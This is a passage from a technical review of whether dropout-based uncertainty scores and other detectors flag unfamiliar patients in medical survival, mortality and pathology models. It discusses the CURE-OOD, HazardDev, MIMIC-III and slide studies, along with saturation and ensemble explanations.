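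The network was a three-dimensional vision transformer, which processes an image in patches, with an MTLR output over eight time intervals. The table gives the AUROCs for dropout. The last column gives the average for HazardDev, a detector that Zhao and colleagues added.

| Outcome | Pixel spacing | Exposure time | Slice thickness | Tube current | Dropout average | HazardDev average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
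| Death | 0.535 | 0.404 | 0.478 | 0.471 | 0.472 | 0.587 |
| Local recurrence | 0.393 | 0.443 | 0.457 | 0.501 | 0.449 | 0.585 |
| Regional recurrence | 0.431 | 0.378 | 0.515 | 0.541 | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| Distant spread | 0.539 | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.492 | 0.515 | 0.560 |

With 100 patients per group, the standard error of one AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so most of these 16 figures are indistinguishable from guessing. Three are more than two standard errors below 0.5, and none is that far above it. If the test groups are independent, the averages over the four settings have a standard error of roughly 0.02, so only the average for local recurrence is clearly below guessing.

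Under the exposure-time shift, the AUROC was below 0.5 for all four outcomes. These results are not independent, since the models for one setting probably share most of their test patients. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the transformer with a ResNet, an older type of image network, the AUROC for death under the same shift was almost unchanged at 0.411. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore does not seem to depend on one architecture, though the test patients may again be the same.

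A bigger problem is that neither the paper nor its appendix explains how the dropout score was calculated, or gives the drop rate or number of passes. The score might be the standard deviation of predicted survival or the spread of the network's raw outputs. It might also not measure spread at all, since some image classification software uses the name "dropout" for a method that averages the passes and takes the highest class probability. The CURE-OOD figures are therefore weaker evidence about the spread of sampled survival curves than the SEER figures, where the calculation is known.

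### Why familiar scans can look less familiar

Eight of the other detectors in CURE-OOD come from image classification. They use the network's logits, the raw numbers that it converts into probabilities. In classification, a large logit usually means strong evidence for a class, so these detectors treat large logits as a sign of a familiar image. Several of them tended to rank unfamiliar scans as more familiar than the familiar ones. One of these, Energy, had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.45.

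Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to how MTLR works. The logit for an event in a given interval is the sum of the scores at all later time points. Few patients die early, so training pushes the early logits to strongly negative values. They argue that on OOD scans the fitted weights produce weaker responses and the logits move towards zero. These logits are larger than the strongly negative ones, so a classification detector scores the scans as more familiar.

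In the earlier MTLR example, scores of −2, −1 and 0 give logits of −3, −1, 0 and 0. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, which is 0.88 here, and a higher value marks a scan as more familiar. If an OOD scan halves the scores to −1, −0.5 and 0, the logits become −1.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. Energy rises to 1.04, so the OOD scan looks more familiar than the first scan. The predicted chance of an event in the first interval also rises, from 2% to 8%.

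The derivation in the appendix has a mistake, although its conclusion that the early logits fall is correct. The main text codes a patient who is still alive at a time point as 0, so raising the likelihood lowers that patient's score at that point, and the early logits fall. The appendix codes these patients as 1, which gives the update a positive sign and contradicts its conclusion. Using the main text's coding fixes the derivation.

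Zhao and colleagues' plots for death show OOD logits moving towards zero under two scanner shifts, but this is not a general rule, because an unfamiliar input doesn't have to weaken the network's response. The 35-year-old in the linear example was five standard deviations from the average age, and that distance made the input larger.

Their account concerns logits and does not directly explain the dropout results, but it may still apply to them. If an OOD scan gives smaller products of weight and input in the linear unit described earlier, both the output and its spread shrink. Unfamiliar scans would then get lower dropout scores. This remains a guess because nobody has published the sampled outputs.

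### HazardDev ranks patients by predicted risk

Zhao and colleagues offer HazardDev as a simple detector suited to survival models. It compares a patient's predicted hazard h(tᵢ) in each interval with the average hazard h̄(tᵢ) in the training data and adds up the differences:

HazardDev = Σᵢ [h(tᵢ) − h̄(tᵢ)].

They describe a large value as a sign that the patient's hazard curve differs from those of the training population. But the score adds up signed differences from the average hazards, so below-average hazards lower it. Suppose the average hazards in three intervals are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. A patient with exactly these hazards scores 0, and one with hazards of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 scores 0.30. A patient with hazards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 scores −0.24, and so ranks as more familiar than the average patient.

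Ranking patients by HazardDev is identical to ranking them by the sum of their predicted hazards, because the sum of the training average is the same for every patient. The detector therefore flags patients with high predicted risk, and it works only if the unfamiliar group happens to have a higher predicted risk. Using absolute differences would make it measure deviation in both directions, but the paper does not test that version.

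In CURE-OOD, the unfamiliar group tended to have a higher predicted risk. All 16 of HazardDev's AUROCs were above 0.5, ranging from 0.520 to 0.646. Two figure captions in the paper contradict each other about whether OOD or familiar scans had the higher average hazard, and the AUROCs agree with the one that says OOD scans did.

The reason for the higher predicted risk is less clear. The network may misread scans made with other settings, but some of the difference might be real, because the two groups in CURE-OOD are different patients. The data were collected over 12 years, and patients with longer exposures could have differed in body size, tumour or treatment. Zhao and colleagues do not compare the actual outcomes of the two groups.

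HazardDev's advantage over the best competing detector also differs from what the paper's text states. The text gives improvements in average AUROC of 0.109 for death, 0.062 for local recurrence, 0.029 for regional recurrence and 0.004 for distant spread, but the results table gives 0.091, 0.064, 0.034 and 0.012. The advantage for distant spread is negligible in both. For that outcome, HazardDev came first only for exposure time, and dropout had the best result of all ten detectors for slice thickness, with an AUROC of 0.557.

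### Detectability and the loss of accuracy

Missing an OOD patient matters most when the shift also worsens the prediction. In CURE-OOD, the C-index was lower on OOD scans for all 16 models. The average drop was 0.04 for death, 0.09 for local recurrence, 0.11 for regional recurrence and 0.12 for distant spread. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models of rarer events are less robust. The C-index is also noisier for rarer events, because a test group of 100 patients would have only about six regional recurrences. Even with about 33 deaths per group, the standard error of the C-index is roughly 0.06, so none of the four drops for death is convincing by itself.

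The next table averages the results over the four outcomes.

| Scanner setting | Loss of C-index | Dropout AUROC | HazardDev AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | 0.147 | 0.425 | 0.629 |
| Tube current | 0.091 | 0.501 | 0.551 |
| Slice thickness | 0.065 | 0.502 | 0.533 |
| Pixel spacing | 0.058 | 0.475 | 0.589 |

Exposure time caused the largest loss of accuracy and also gave dropout its lowest AUROC, so the dropout score was least helpful where a warning was most needed. Across all 16 models, the linear correlation between the loss of C-index and the dropout AUROC was −0.21, compared with 0.26 for HazardDev. Sixteen noisy points are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no evidence here that dropout detects unfamiliar patients better when the model loses more accuracy.

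### How far the two studies agree

Dropout AUROCs were similar in the two studies, ranging from 0.36 to 0.52 in the SEER test and from 0.38 to 0.56 in CURE-OOD. This similarity is more persuasive because the studies differed so much. The SEER test used tables of clinical characteristics, tens of thousands of patients and a shift between groups with different diseases or causes of death. CURE-OOD used images, 100 patients per group and a shift in how the scanner took the images.

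The low AUROCs may have different causes, however. A better prognosis in the heart disease group could explain the SEER result on DeepSurv, but this explanation fits CURE-OOD less well, because the OOD patients there had a higher predicted risk. Only a third of the patients in the collection died, so most predicted survival probabilities were probably above 50%, and a higher risk would move them closer to the level where the standard deviation of survival is largest. If Zhao and colleagues used that standard deviation as the score, the difference in prognosis should have pushed dropout's AUROC for death above 0.5, but it was 0.404 under the exposure shift. Either the spread in log-odds was considerably smaller for OOD scans, or they used a different score.

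The two studies do not refute the age and stage results of 2020. Neither tests the spike-and-slab network that produced them, and neither leaves an age or stage group out of training. The most similar model they test is BNNSurv, which also draws random weights, and its AUROC of 0.483 on the heart disease patients is no better than guessing. But BNNSurv was trained on patients of all ages, and an older heart disease patient differed much less from its training data than a woman of 50 did from the data of a network trained only on patients over 60.

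Most other recent work on uncertainty in survival models has not tested whether they can detect unfamiliar patients. Lillelund and colleagues wrote in 2024 that dropout was still little used in survival analysis. *NeuralSurv* (Monod, Micheli and Bhatt, 2025) presents a Bayesian network as the first deep survival model with Bayesian uncertainty, although the breast cancer network of 2020 came earlier. Its abstract reports better calibration than competing models and equal or better ranking, on synthetic and real data, but does not mention unfamiliar patients. *DPsurv* includes dropout and a deep ensemble in its comparison of accuracy on microscope slides, where their C-indices were almost equal, at 0.645 and 0.648.

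*Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) reviews this small literature before checking the calibration of three models that combine slides with gene expression. It lists NeuralSurv, SurvUnc and M2EF-NNs. M2EF-NNs predicts cancer survival from several kinds of data but treats the task as classification. The paper's experiments with newly trained models used 1,004 breast cancer patients from TCGA, 85% of them censored, and tested calibration on patients from that same collection.

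## Evidence from mortality classifiers and pathology models

Few survival studies have tested whether sampled predictions identify unfamiliar patients, so evidence from related models is useful. Several research groups have trained networks to predict whether intensive care patients will die in hospital, then tested the networks' uncertainty scores on kinds of patients missing from the training data. Predicting death in hospital is a survival problem with a single horizon. If the predicted probability of death is p, the survival probability is S = 1 − p, and both have the same standard deviation across dropout passes. Because the output is logistic, the factor S(1 − S) applies here too, so the scores again depend on prognosis.

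These studies have no censoring, because every patient leaves the hospital alive or dead. They also have no survival curve, so the researchers don't have to choose time points or average over them. Follow-up ends at discharge, which comes at different times for different patients, so someone who goes home and dies a week later counts as a survivor. The results are therefore evidence about dropout and the scores computed from it, but not about how either behaves with censored data.

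### Patient groups left out of training

*Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020) used the same 21,139 adult stays as Ulmer and colleagues. The stays come from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and about 13% ended in death. The networks received summaries of the first 48 hours, such as a patient's lowest heart rate or average blood pressure. Ulmer and colleagues also used 38,072 stays from eICU, which covers many American hospitals.

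The dropout network predicted death well, so poor predictions would not explain a failure to detect unfamiliar patients. The chance that it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived was 0.849 on MIMIC-III and 0.844 on eICU, compared with 0.835 and 0.823 for logistic regression.

To test whether uncertainty scores could flag unfamiliar patients, the researchers removed one group from the training data, trained the network on the rest, and compared the removed group's scores with those of held-out familiar patients. They did this for groups defined by sex, ethnicity, type of admission and diagnosis, including epilepsy, thyroid disorders and kidney failure. The scores were the standard deviation across passes, predictive entropy and mutual information. None reliably identified the removed groups, whether the predictions came from dropout, random weights or ensembles.

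The exception was newborns, whom the researchers could test only in MIMIC-III. The training data contained only adults, and the dropout network's AUROC for predicting death fell to 0.34 on newborns. A warning was therefore badly needed, but a hospital could have flagged these patients by their date of birth.

Ulmer and colleagues checked that the removed groups differed from the remaining patients. Elective admissions, for example, differed significantly in 64% of the 588 features. That percentage alone doesn't show that the groups were easy to separate, because with about 2,800 elective patients and several times as many others, a difference of roughly 0.05 standard deviations is enough for significance. A detector using one feature with such a difference would have an AUROC of about 0.52, though many small differences can add up.

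Meijerink and colleagues also found detection AUROCs close to 0.5 for most groups, using 100 dropout passes, an ensemble of five networks, and logistic regression refitted to resampled data. The exceptions were emergency patients, whom their models detected best, and elective patients, who got lower uncertainty scores than the familiar patients.

### Corrupted values and data from other hospitals

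Ulmer and colleagues also simulated faulty records by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 features. A useful uncertainty score should rise as the values become more extreme, but for most methods the detection AUROC fell, ending far below 0.5. Meijerink and colleagues found the same with 30 features. An extreme input can push the predicted risk close to 0% or 100% in every pass, so the predictions have little spread or entropy.

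Meijerink and colleagues partly defend this behavior, arguing that if risk rises with body temperature, a model can reasonably predict an extremely high risk at 100 °C. But no patient has that temperature, and the hospital needs to know that the record is wrong.

Two of the sampling methods resisted the effect. One was an anchored ensemble, in which training pulls each network towards its own randomly drawn weights. This is similar to the fixed random networks that Osband and colleagues added to their ensembles. The anchored ensemble lost little accuracy, predicting death with AUROCs of 0.837 and 0.832. The other method, a form of Gaussian variational inference, predicted death with AUROCs of only 0.628 and 0.611. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions varied because it had fitted the data badly.

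They then treated all eICU patients as unfamiliar to the networks trained on MIMIC-III, and all MIMIC-III patients as unfamiliar to the networks trained on eICU. The two datasets barely overlapped when plotted together. Dropout's detection scores improved slightly for networks trained on MIMIC-III but not for those trained on eICU. In this case, missing the shift did little harm to the ranking of patients by risk. The dropout network predicted death with an AUROC of 0.87 in both directions, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities were accurate.

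### Conflicting results for emergency admissions

The two studies disagree about emergency patients, even though they have two authors in common and use the same hospital stays. In Ulmer and colleagues' tests, the uncertainty scores identified emergency patients barely better than chance. The dropout network's AUROC for predicting death was 0.74 in this group, compared with 0.85 for patients in general. Ulmer and colleagues use this as an example of how a hospital could receive poor predictions without any warning.

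Meijerink and colleagues used only the entropy of the average prediction, which ranks patients by how close their predicted risk is to 50%. Among emergency patients, 14.8% died, compared with 3.4% of elective patients. Those risks have entropies of 0.42 and 0.15, so predictions for emergency patients can seem more uncertain simply because the patients are sicker. This difference in risk would also explain why elective patients got unusually low scores when they were the unfamiliar group. Unfamiliarity can explain the emergency patients' higher scores but not these low ones.

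Meijerink and colleagues also gave deaths extra weight in training to offset the larger number of survivors. With only elective patients in the training data, each death counts about 28 times as much as a survival. This multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 28, so a true risk of 1% becomes a prediction of 22%, and 5% becomes 60%. Entropy is still higher for the patient at 5% risk, at 0.67 compared with 0.53. But at a true risk of 10%, the prediction is 76% and entropy falls to 0.55, so with these weights a sicker patient does not always have higher entropy.

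Withholding predictions for the patients with the highest entropy improved the ranking of the remaining patients when the weights were used, but made it worse when they were not.

The choice of measure cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Ulmer and colleagues tested entropy too. Their paper doesn't mention class weights. Without weights, entropy rises with predicted risk up to 50%, so emergency patients should have stood out if the network had given them higher risks. It may not have, because only about 2,000 elective patients, with around 70 deaths, were available for training, and an unweighted network can achieve a low loss by predicting a low risk for almost everyone. Retraining the network with and without weights, and reporting the average predicted risk in each group, would test this guess.

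The networks also differed in other ways. Ulmer and colleagues used one hidden layer of 50 units, a 33% dropout rate and 14 clinical variables. Meijerink and colleagues used two layers of 100 units, a 50% dropout rate and 17 variables. Any of these differences could have changed the predicted risks.

The appendix by Ulmer and colleagues contains two errors, but neither is likely to explain the conflict. The printed formula for the standard deviation omits the square, so it always gives zero, and the text describes entropy as low when a prediction is evenly split, when it is actually high. If the software had also reversed the entropy score, a true AUROC of 0.7 would have appeared as 0.3, not near 0.5.

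### When higher risk looks like unfamiliarity

Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021) provide clearer evidence in *BEDS-Bench* that risk can be mistaken for unfamiliarity. They combined MIMIC-III with records from a children's hospital in China and tested seven models. None used dropout, but one was a recurrent network with random weights and another was SNGP, the distance-aware network described earlier. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the predicted risk.

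In one experiment, models were trained on patients aged 15 to 50 and tested on older ones. The table compares AUROCs for detecting the older patients with AUROCs for predicting death among them.

| Age of test patients | Detection, logistic regression | Detection, SNGP | Detection, random weights | Death, logistic regression | Death, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.490 | 0.757 | 0.793 |
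| 60–70 | 0.563 | 0.571 | 0.488 | 0.711 | 0.744 |
| 70–80 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.496 | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| Over 80 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.488 | 0.611 | 0.667 |

Logistic regression has no sampled predictions and no measure of distance from the training data, yet it detected older patients almost as well as SNGP. A likely reason is that older patients had higher predicted risks, closer to 50%. The network with random weights did not flag unfamiliar patients at any age, even though its AUROC for death fell from 0.775 on familiar patients to 0.667 on those over 80.

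The results were more extreme when Avati and colleagues trained on newborns, of whom about 0.5% died, and tested on adults. SNGP had a detection AUROC of 1.000, but an ordinary network had 0.000, so it was more confident about practically every adult than about any newborn. The network with random weights scored 0.020. The ordinary network's AUROC for predicting death among adults was 0.44, so its confident predictions ranked them worse than chance.

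Models trained on one sex predicted death about as well in the other, and all detection AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.51. Ulmer and colleagues treat such a result as a failure. Avati and colleagues object that there is little reason to lower confidence in predictions that remain accurate. That is a fair reason not to count every AUROC near 0.5 against dropout, but it doesn't apply to the missed emergency patients, for whom accuracy did fall. A hospital usually can't tell which case it is facing until the outcomes are known.

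They also question whether entropy measures confidence when deaths are rare. Suppose 10% of patients die, and a predicted risk of 12% best separates those who die from those who survive. A predicted risk of 45% has nearly the highest possible entropy, but it is so far above 12% that it could equally be called a confident prediction of death. The standard deviation across dropout passes has a similar problem, because S(1 − S) is largest at 50% whatever the death rate.

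### Autoencoders and other models of the patient records

A hospital can also look for unfamiliar patients without using the mortality predictions. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on familiar records, it should reconstruct unusual ones less accurately, so the reconstruction error can serve as a score for unfamiliarity. Density models estimate how common a record is in the training data.

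Meijerink and colleagues found that a variational autoencoder, which adds random variation to the compressed record, had a detection AUROC above 0.5 for every removed group. It was also their only method that reliably detected corrupted values, but it had no clear advantage over dropout for patients with new diagnoses. Ulmer and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder and a simple density model did well on corrupted values and on data from other hospitals but missed most of the removed groups.

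In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested seven models of the records and 17 scores based on networks that predict mortality, using eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the Boston hospital. They did not test MC dropout, but they included the highest class probability from a single network, which gives the same ranking as entropy for a yes/no outcome. The table shows some of the detection AUROCs. A normalising flow is a density model that transforms the data towards a normal distribution, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient's internal representation is from the training average of each class.

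| Training data and unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance, residual network | Class probability, plain network | Class probability, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, patients from MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.512 | 0.743 |
| MIMIC-IV, patients from eICU | 0.998 | 0.874 | 0.997 | 0.134 | 0.661 |
| eICU over 70, younger patients | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.463 | 0.481 |
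| MIMIC-IV over 70, younger patients | 0.568 | 0.516 | 0.554 | 0.524 | 0.534 |
| MIMIC-IV heart unit, other units | 0.794 | 0.318 | 0.740 | 0.660 | 0.776 |
| eICU, one value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.913 | 0.142 | 0.713 |
| MIMIC-IV, one value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.866 | 0.757 | 0.854 | 0.218 | 0.629 |

The autoencoder almost perfectly separated patients from the two data sources, but it could not separate younger patients from those over 70. Its score combines errors across many clinical measurements, so a modest change in a few of them can have little effect on the total. The age groups may also overlap so much that no score based on these measurements could separate them well. The 110% rise in Loya and colleagues' age experiment is therefore harder to generalize, because recorded age was one of their network's most important inputs.

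Density models can also rank patients in the wrong order. The flow detected every MIMIC-IV patient when trained on eICU, but scored 0.318 at separating patients first admitted to the heart unit from those first admitted elsewhere. The mortality networks' results depended on which score was used. Mahalanobis distance often matched the autoencoder, but the plain network's class probability scored far below 0.5 on eICU patients and corrupted values. A transformer reduced this overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

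Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, recommend choosing test groups that a particular hospital might encounter. These could be patients whom the researchers excluded when building the model, such as those of another age or on another treatment, or patients with a disease withheld from training. They also suggest asking doctors to check which measurements caused a high score.

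One study applied this approach to intensive care records in Amsterdam, using a model that predicted death or readmission after discharge. It tested only density models and similar methods, citing the earlier failures of prediction-based scores. In detecting 130 COVID-19 patients, the flow achieved an AUROC above 0.90, while autoencoders scored above 0.70. For patients who had received certain drugs to support the heart or blood pressure, the flow reached 0.97 to 0.98.

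The COVID-19 result may partly reflect changes in care or recording. The flow also scored above 0.90 on 140 patients with only suspected COVID-19. Both groups came from a data collection built during the pandemic, whereas the published Amsterdam records cover 2003 to 2016.

Four of these five health-record studies share an author, Giovanni Cinà, and three of those four use MIMIC-III, a dataset from one Boston hospital. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated groups would be. The fifth study, *BEDS-Bench*, comes from a separate team but also uses MIMIC-III.

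### Lymphoma and lung cancer slides

The most favorable results for dropout come from microscope slides. In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish follicular lymphoma from a benign enlargement of the lymph node. They split each slide into small patches, averaged the predictions over the patches, and used the variance across dropout passes as the uncertainty score.

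To test the networks on unfamiliar data, they trained them only on slides from their own center in Toulouse. The networks were perfect on held-out Toulouse slides, but their diagnostic AUROC fell to between 0.63 and 0.69 on a test set that included slides from Dijon. A variance threshold that rejected no more than 10% of the Toulouse slides rejected over half of the Dijon slides. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, this would correspond to a detection AUROC of about 0.82, much better than any dropout result on survival models.

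This shift also made the diagnoses less accurate, so a warning was useful. But only 24 slides came from Dijon, and if 12 were rejected, the 95% interval for the rejection rate would run from about 30% to 70%. Diagnoses on the slides that passed the threshold were no more accurate than on the whole test set. Syrykh and colleagues conclude that dropout variance could not separate individual cases from the two centers, although it could show that a batch of slides was unsuitable for the network.

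The study also tested 65 slides of other lymphomas, for which neither available diagnosis was correct. These slides tended to have higher variance than familiar ones, but the paper gives no AUROC for this comparison.

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, trained networks on 941 slides to distinguish lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. They ran 30 dropout passes on each patch and chose the uncertainty thresholds using only training data. They criticize earlier studies for choosing thresholds after seeing the uncertainty scores in the validation data.

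On patients from an external multi-institution collection, diagnostic AUROC was 0.93 without dropout scores and 0.99 among high-confidence predictions, and accuracy rose from 85.3% to 97.5%. On slides from the Mayo Clinic, accuracy rose from 94.1% to 100%. These experiments test selective prediction rather than detection of unfamiliar slides, but they show that thresholds chosen on the training data can remain useful at other hospitals.

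A more direct test used 4,015 slides of tumors from other organs that belonged to neither type. The method marked 78.5% of them as low-confidence and gave the other 862 a high-confidence diagnosis, which was necessarily wrong. Across the cross-validation experiments, it marked about 18% of familiar slides as low-confidence. Assuming normal distributions as before, these rates correspond to a detection AUROC of about 0.89.

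Another experiment suggests that the uncertainty score responds to ambiguity as well as to unfamiliar images. Dolezal and colleagues generated artificial images halfway between the two cancer types, gave them random labels and added them to the training data. Although the networks had trained on many such images, they marked more than 99% of the artificial test slides as low-confidence. If dropout measured only unfamiliarity, the uncertainty scores for these slides should have been low.

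### Why unfamiliar slides may be easier to detect

These explanations are inferences from how the studies worked, and nobody has tested them side by side on slides and survival records.

Averaging scores across the patches of a slide can make a small shift easier to detect. A different stain can alter the color of every patch, and the median external slide in Dolezal and colleagues' study had over 1,000 patches. If a shift raises the average patch score by only 0.2 standard deviations, the detection AUROC for single patches is about 0.56. Averaging 25 independent patches would raise it to 0.76, and averaging 100 would raise it to 0.92. Neighboring patches are similar, so the real gain is smaller. Averaging also strengthens a signal in the wrong direction, so 100 independent patches would turn an AUROC of 0.44 into 0.08. A survival model usually receives one record or scan per patient, so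 it has no comparable set of scores to average.

Tumor type is also much easier to predict than death. In the lymphoma study, the predicted probability was close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere on typical familiar slides. The factor S(1 − S) becomes 21 times as large if an unfamiliar stain moves a prediction from 99% to 70%, but only 1.6 times as large if a patient's predicted survival moves from 85% to 70%. Familiar patients in a survival study often have predictions well away from 0 and 1 because their outcomes depend partly on chance, so an unfamiliar patient with a similar prediction doesn't stand out.

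Dropout can still fail on slides when the unfamiliar tissue resembles a known class. In *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020) trained networks to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, then tested whether the networks' uncertainty revealed squamous cell carcinoma from the head and neck. MC dropout had a detection AUROC of 0.598, compared with 0.641 for an ordinary network and 0.732 for an ensemble of five. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reached 0.863. On the slides that looked least like breast cancer, dropout's AUROC rose to 0.675 but was still lower than those of the other methods.

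Thagaard and colleagues measured confidence by the highest class probability for every method, so they did not test the standard deviation across passes. The dropout network distinguished the unfamiliar cancer from normal tissue with 89% accuracy, so its confidence about whether cancer was present was often justified, but that confidence gave a pathologist little warning that the cancer was of a different kind.

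Class balance may also matter. The lymphoma and lung cancer studies had nearly equal numbers of slides in their two classes. When Dolezal and colleagues made one class ten times as common as the other, high-confidence predictions were no more accurate than predictions from an ordinary network. They caution that the small number of slides could be the cause, since even the largest of these experiments had only 26 slides of the rarer type for training and setting thresholds. In MIMIC-III, survivors also outnumbered deaths by more than six to one.

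## Why the score can stay low for unfamiliar patients

The uncertainty score is low whenever the sampled curves lie close together, which can happen even if the training data contained nobody like the patient. Some causes are specific to dropout, so a better sampling method would remove them. Others would cause the same problem for any score computed from the patient's record.

### Saturation far from the training data

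ReLU units are piecewise linear, so a ReLU network divides the space of possible patients into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. If one input keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the patient eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From then on, the network's outputs change linearly with that input, however far the patient is from the training data.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) uses this property to prove a limit on uncertainty scores for classifiers. A classifier converts its outputs into class probabilities with a softmax function, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. As the outputs move along their straight lines, one normally exceeds the others by a growing margin, and its class gets a probability close to 1. Moving the patient further in the same direction then barely changes the probabilities.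 This happens in each dropout pass or ensemble member, so the score settles at a fixed value. The proof covers the highest class probability, the variance across passes, predictive entropy and mutual information.

The theorem applies to ReLU networks with a softmax output and to one numerical input that grows without limit. It doesn't cover yes/no inputs, and Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it extends to GELU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU. They also require every output to depend on every input in the outermost region. In one of their synthetic examples, about 6% of the plotted points broke this condition. Even when it is met, the condition doesn't guarantee saturation, which requires one output to grow faster than all the others. If the growing input adds the same amount to every output, it satisfies the condition but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

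A fixed score can still be high. If 90% of passes predict certain survival and 10% predict certain death, the standard deviation is 0.3, which is very high. The score is low only if the passes agree on whether the patient will survive. This may explain why the anchored ensemble, whose members differ more from one another, performed better on corrupted intensive care records. On synthetic data, Ulmer and Cinà found large areas of constant uncertainty with dropout and an ordinary ensemble, but less of this with an anchored one.

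DeepHit and MTLR both use a softmax over time intervals, so they can saturate in the same way. A Cox-type network has no softmax, but its survival probability also flattens near 0% and 100%. Suppose the average patient has a predicted five-year survival of 80%, and the log-risk rises by 1.0 for each unit of some input, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across passes. The table shows the results for patients at different distances from the average.

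| Input, relative to the average | Predicted survival at the average slope | Standard deviation of log-risk | Standard deviation of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit above | 55% | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 4 units above | Under 1% | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 4 units below | 99.6% | 1.2 | 0.014 |
| 100 units below | 100% | 30 | 0.02 |

The patient four units below the average has four times the log-risk spread of the patient one unit above, but only about a seventh of the survival spread. The patient four units above still has a fairly high score, because some passes have shallow slopes and predict an appreciable chance of survival. In this example, saturation keeps the score low mainly for unfamiliar patients with a good predicted prognosis.

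A misplaced decimal point could produce a record 100 units from the average, though no real patient is that far away. Fewer than one pass in 2,000 would have a slope with the wrong sign, and these passes account for all the remaining spread. A sample of 100 passes would usually contain none of them, so the score would be almost zero. Detection with the mortality classifiers similarly got worse as researchers multiplied one value by larger factors.

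In a Cox-type model, scoring patients by the spread of their log-risk avoids saturation. But this helps only if that spread grows for unfamiliar patients, and with dropout it often doesn't.

### Dropout noise that ignores the amount of data

*Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* derives the spread of a very simple trained network. The network's output is the sum of K weights, each switched off with probability p, and training fits it to data with an average of ȳ. At the best-fitting weights, the variance across passes is

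K p(1 − p) ȳ² / [K(1 − p) + p]².

The formula does not include the number of training examples. With 500 weights, a drop rate of 20% and an average of 10, dropout gives a standard deviation of 0.22. If individual observations have a standard deviation of 1, 0.22 is the correct standard error for an average of 20 observations. For 2,000 observations the correct figure is 0.022, but dropout still gives 0.22.

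The same paper describes a larger network trained on noisy data whose average was the same for every input. Training reduced all the network's weights to zero and stored the average in its final bias, a constant that dropout does not switch off, so the spread of its predictions disappeared. A survival network that found no useful pattern in its inputs could similarly give every patient the same curve and an uncertainty score of zero.

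Deeper networks can have the same problem. In the December 2025 experiments by Djupskås and colleagues, the dropout spread stayed nearly constant across a gap in the data, unlike the spread from a Gaussian process or a sampled Bayesian network. Increasing the training set from 15 to 150 points improved the dropout network's predictions, but the spread still did not widen noticeably in the gap. Quadrupling the noise widened the intervals everywhere. Retraining from four random starts changed the predictions, but the spread remained nearly constant across the gap.

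The dropout network's large errors in the two-dimensional test were unavoidable, because the missing region contained ripples that no method could have predicted from the surrounding data. But the Gaussian process's uncertainty at least rose there.

The comparison is limited because the dropout network used ReLU units and the Bayesian network used tanh units, so the sampling method was not the only difference between them. All the data were synthetic, and the main experiments used a single drop rate of 15%. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects dropout completely. Still, the result agrees with MacRae and colleagues' finding that dropout's spread did not fall as they added patients to real medical training sets.

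### Shared errors within one training run

All dropout passes come from the same trained network. Suppose two patterns fit the patients over 60 equally well. Risk could keep falling at younger ages, or it could rise again because younger patients have more aggressive tumours. A network that learned the first pattern might predict 90% survival for the 35-year-old, with dropout passes between 88% and 92%. Retraining from another random start might produce the second pattern and a prediction of 60%. The first network's dropout score would be about 0.01, although the two equally well-supported predictions differ by 30 percentage points. An ensemble of three networks with the first pattern and two with the second would have a standard deviation of 0.15.

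Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured this difference in image classifiers. They trained networks from different random starts, then generated variants of each trained network by dropout, two kinds of Gaussian sampling, and moving its weights in random directions. They counted how often each variant's label differed from the original network's, and divided this by the variant's error rate because inaccurate networks disagree more often by chance.

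At similar accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than any of the variants. Dropout samples stayed close to the predictions of the network they came from. The difference between retraining and sampling was larger on harder image collections and with more powerful networks. These comparisons used familiar kinds of images, so they show how little dropout explores the possible solutions but don't directly measure how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

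Retraining also helped in a recent benchmark. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on photographs of textures and of plants and animals from another source. Deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, detected the unfamiliar images clearly better than a single network. Evidential networks, which are designed to estimate their own uncertainty in a single pass, were among the worst methods.

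An ensemble does not remove errors that all its members learn from the same data. If a hospital systematically records tumours as smaller than they are, every network learns the wrong relation between size and survival. Networks with the same architecture can also extrapolate in similar ways. In the SEER test, ensembles did not reverse the ranking for DeepSurv as dropout did, but they still performed close to chance.

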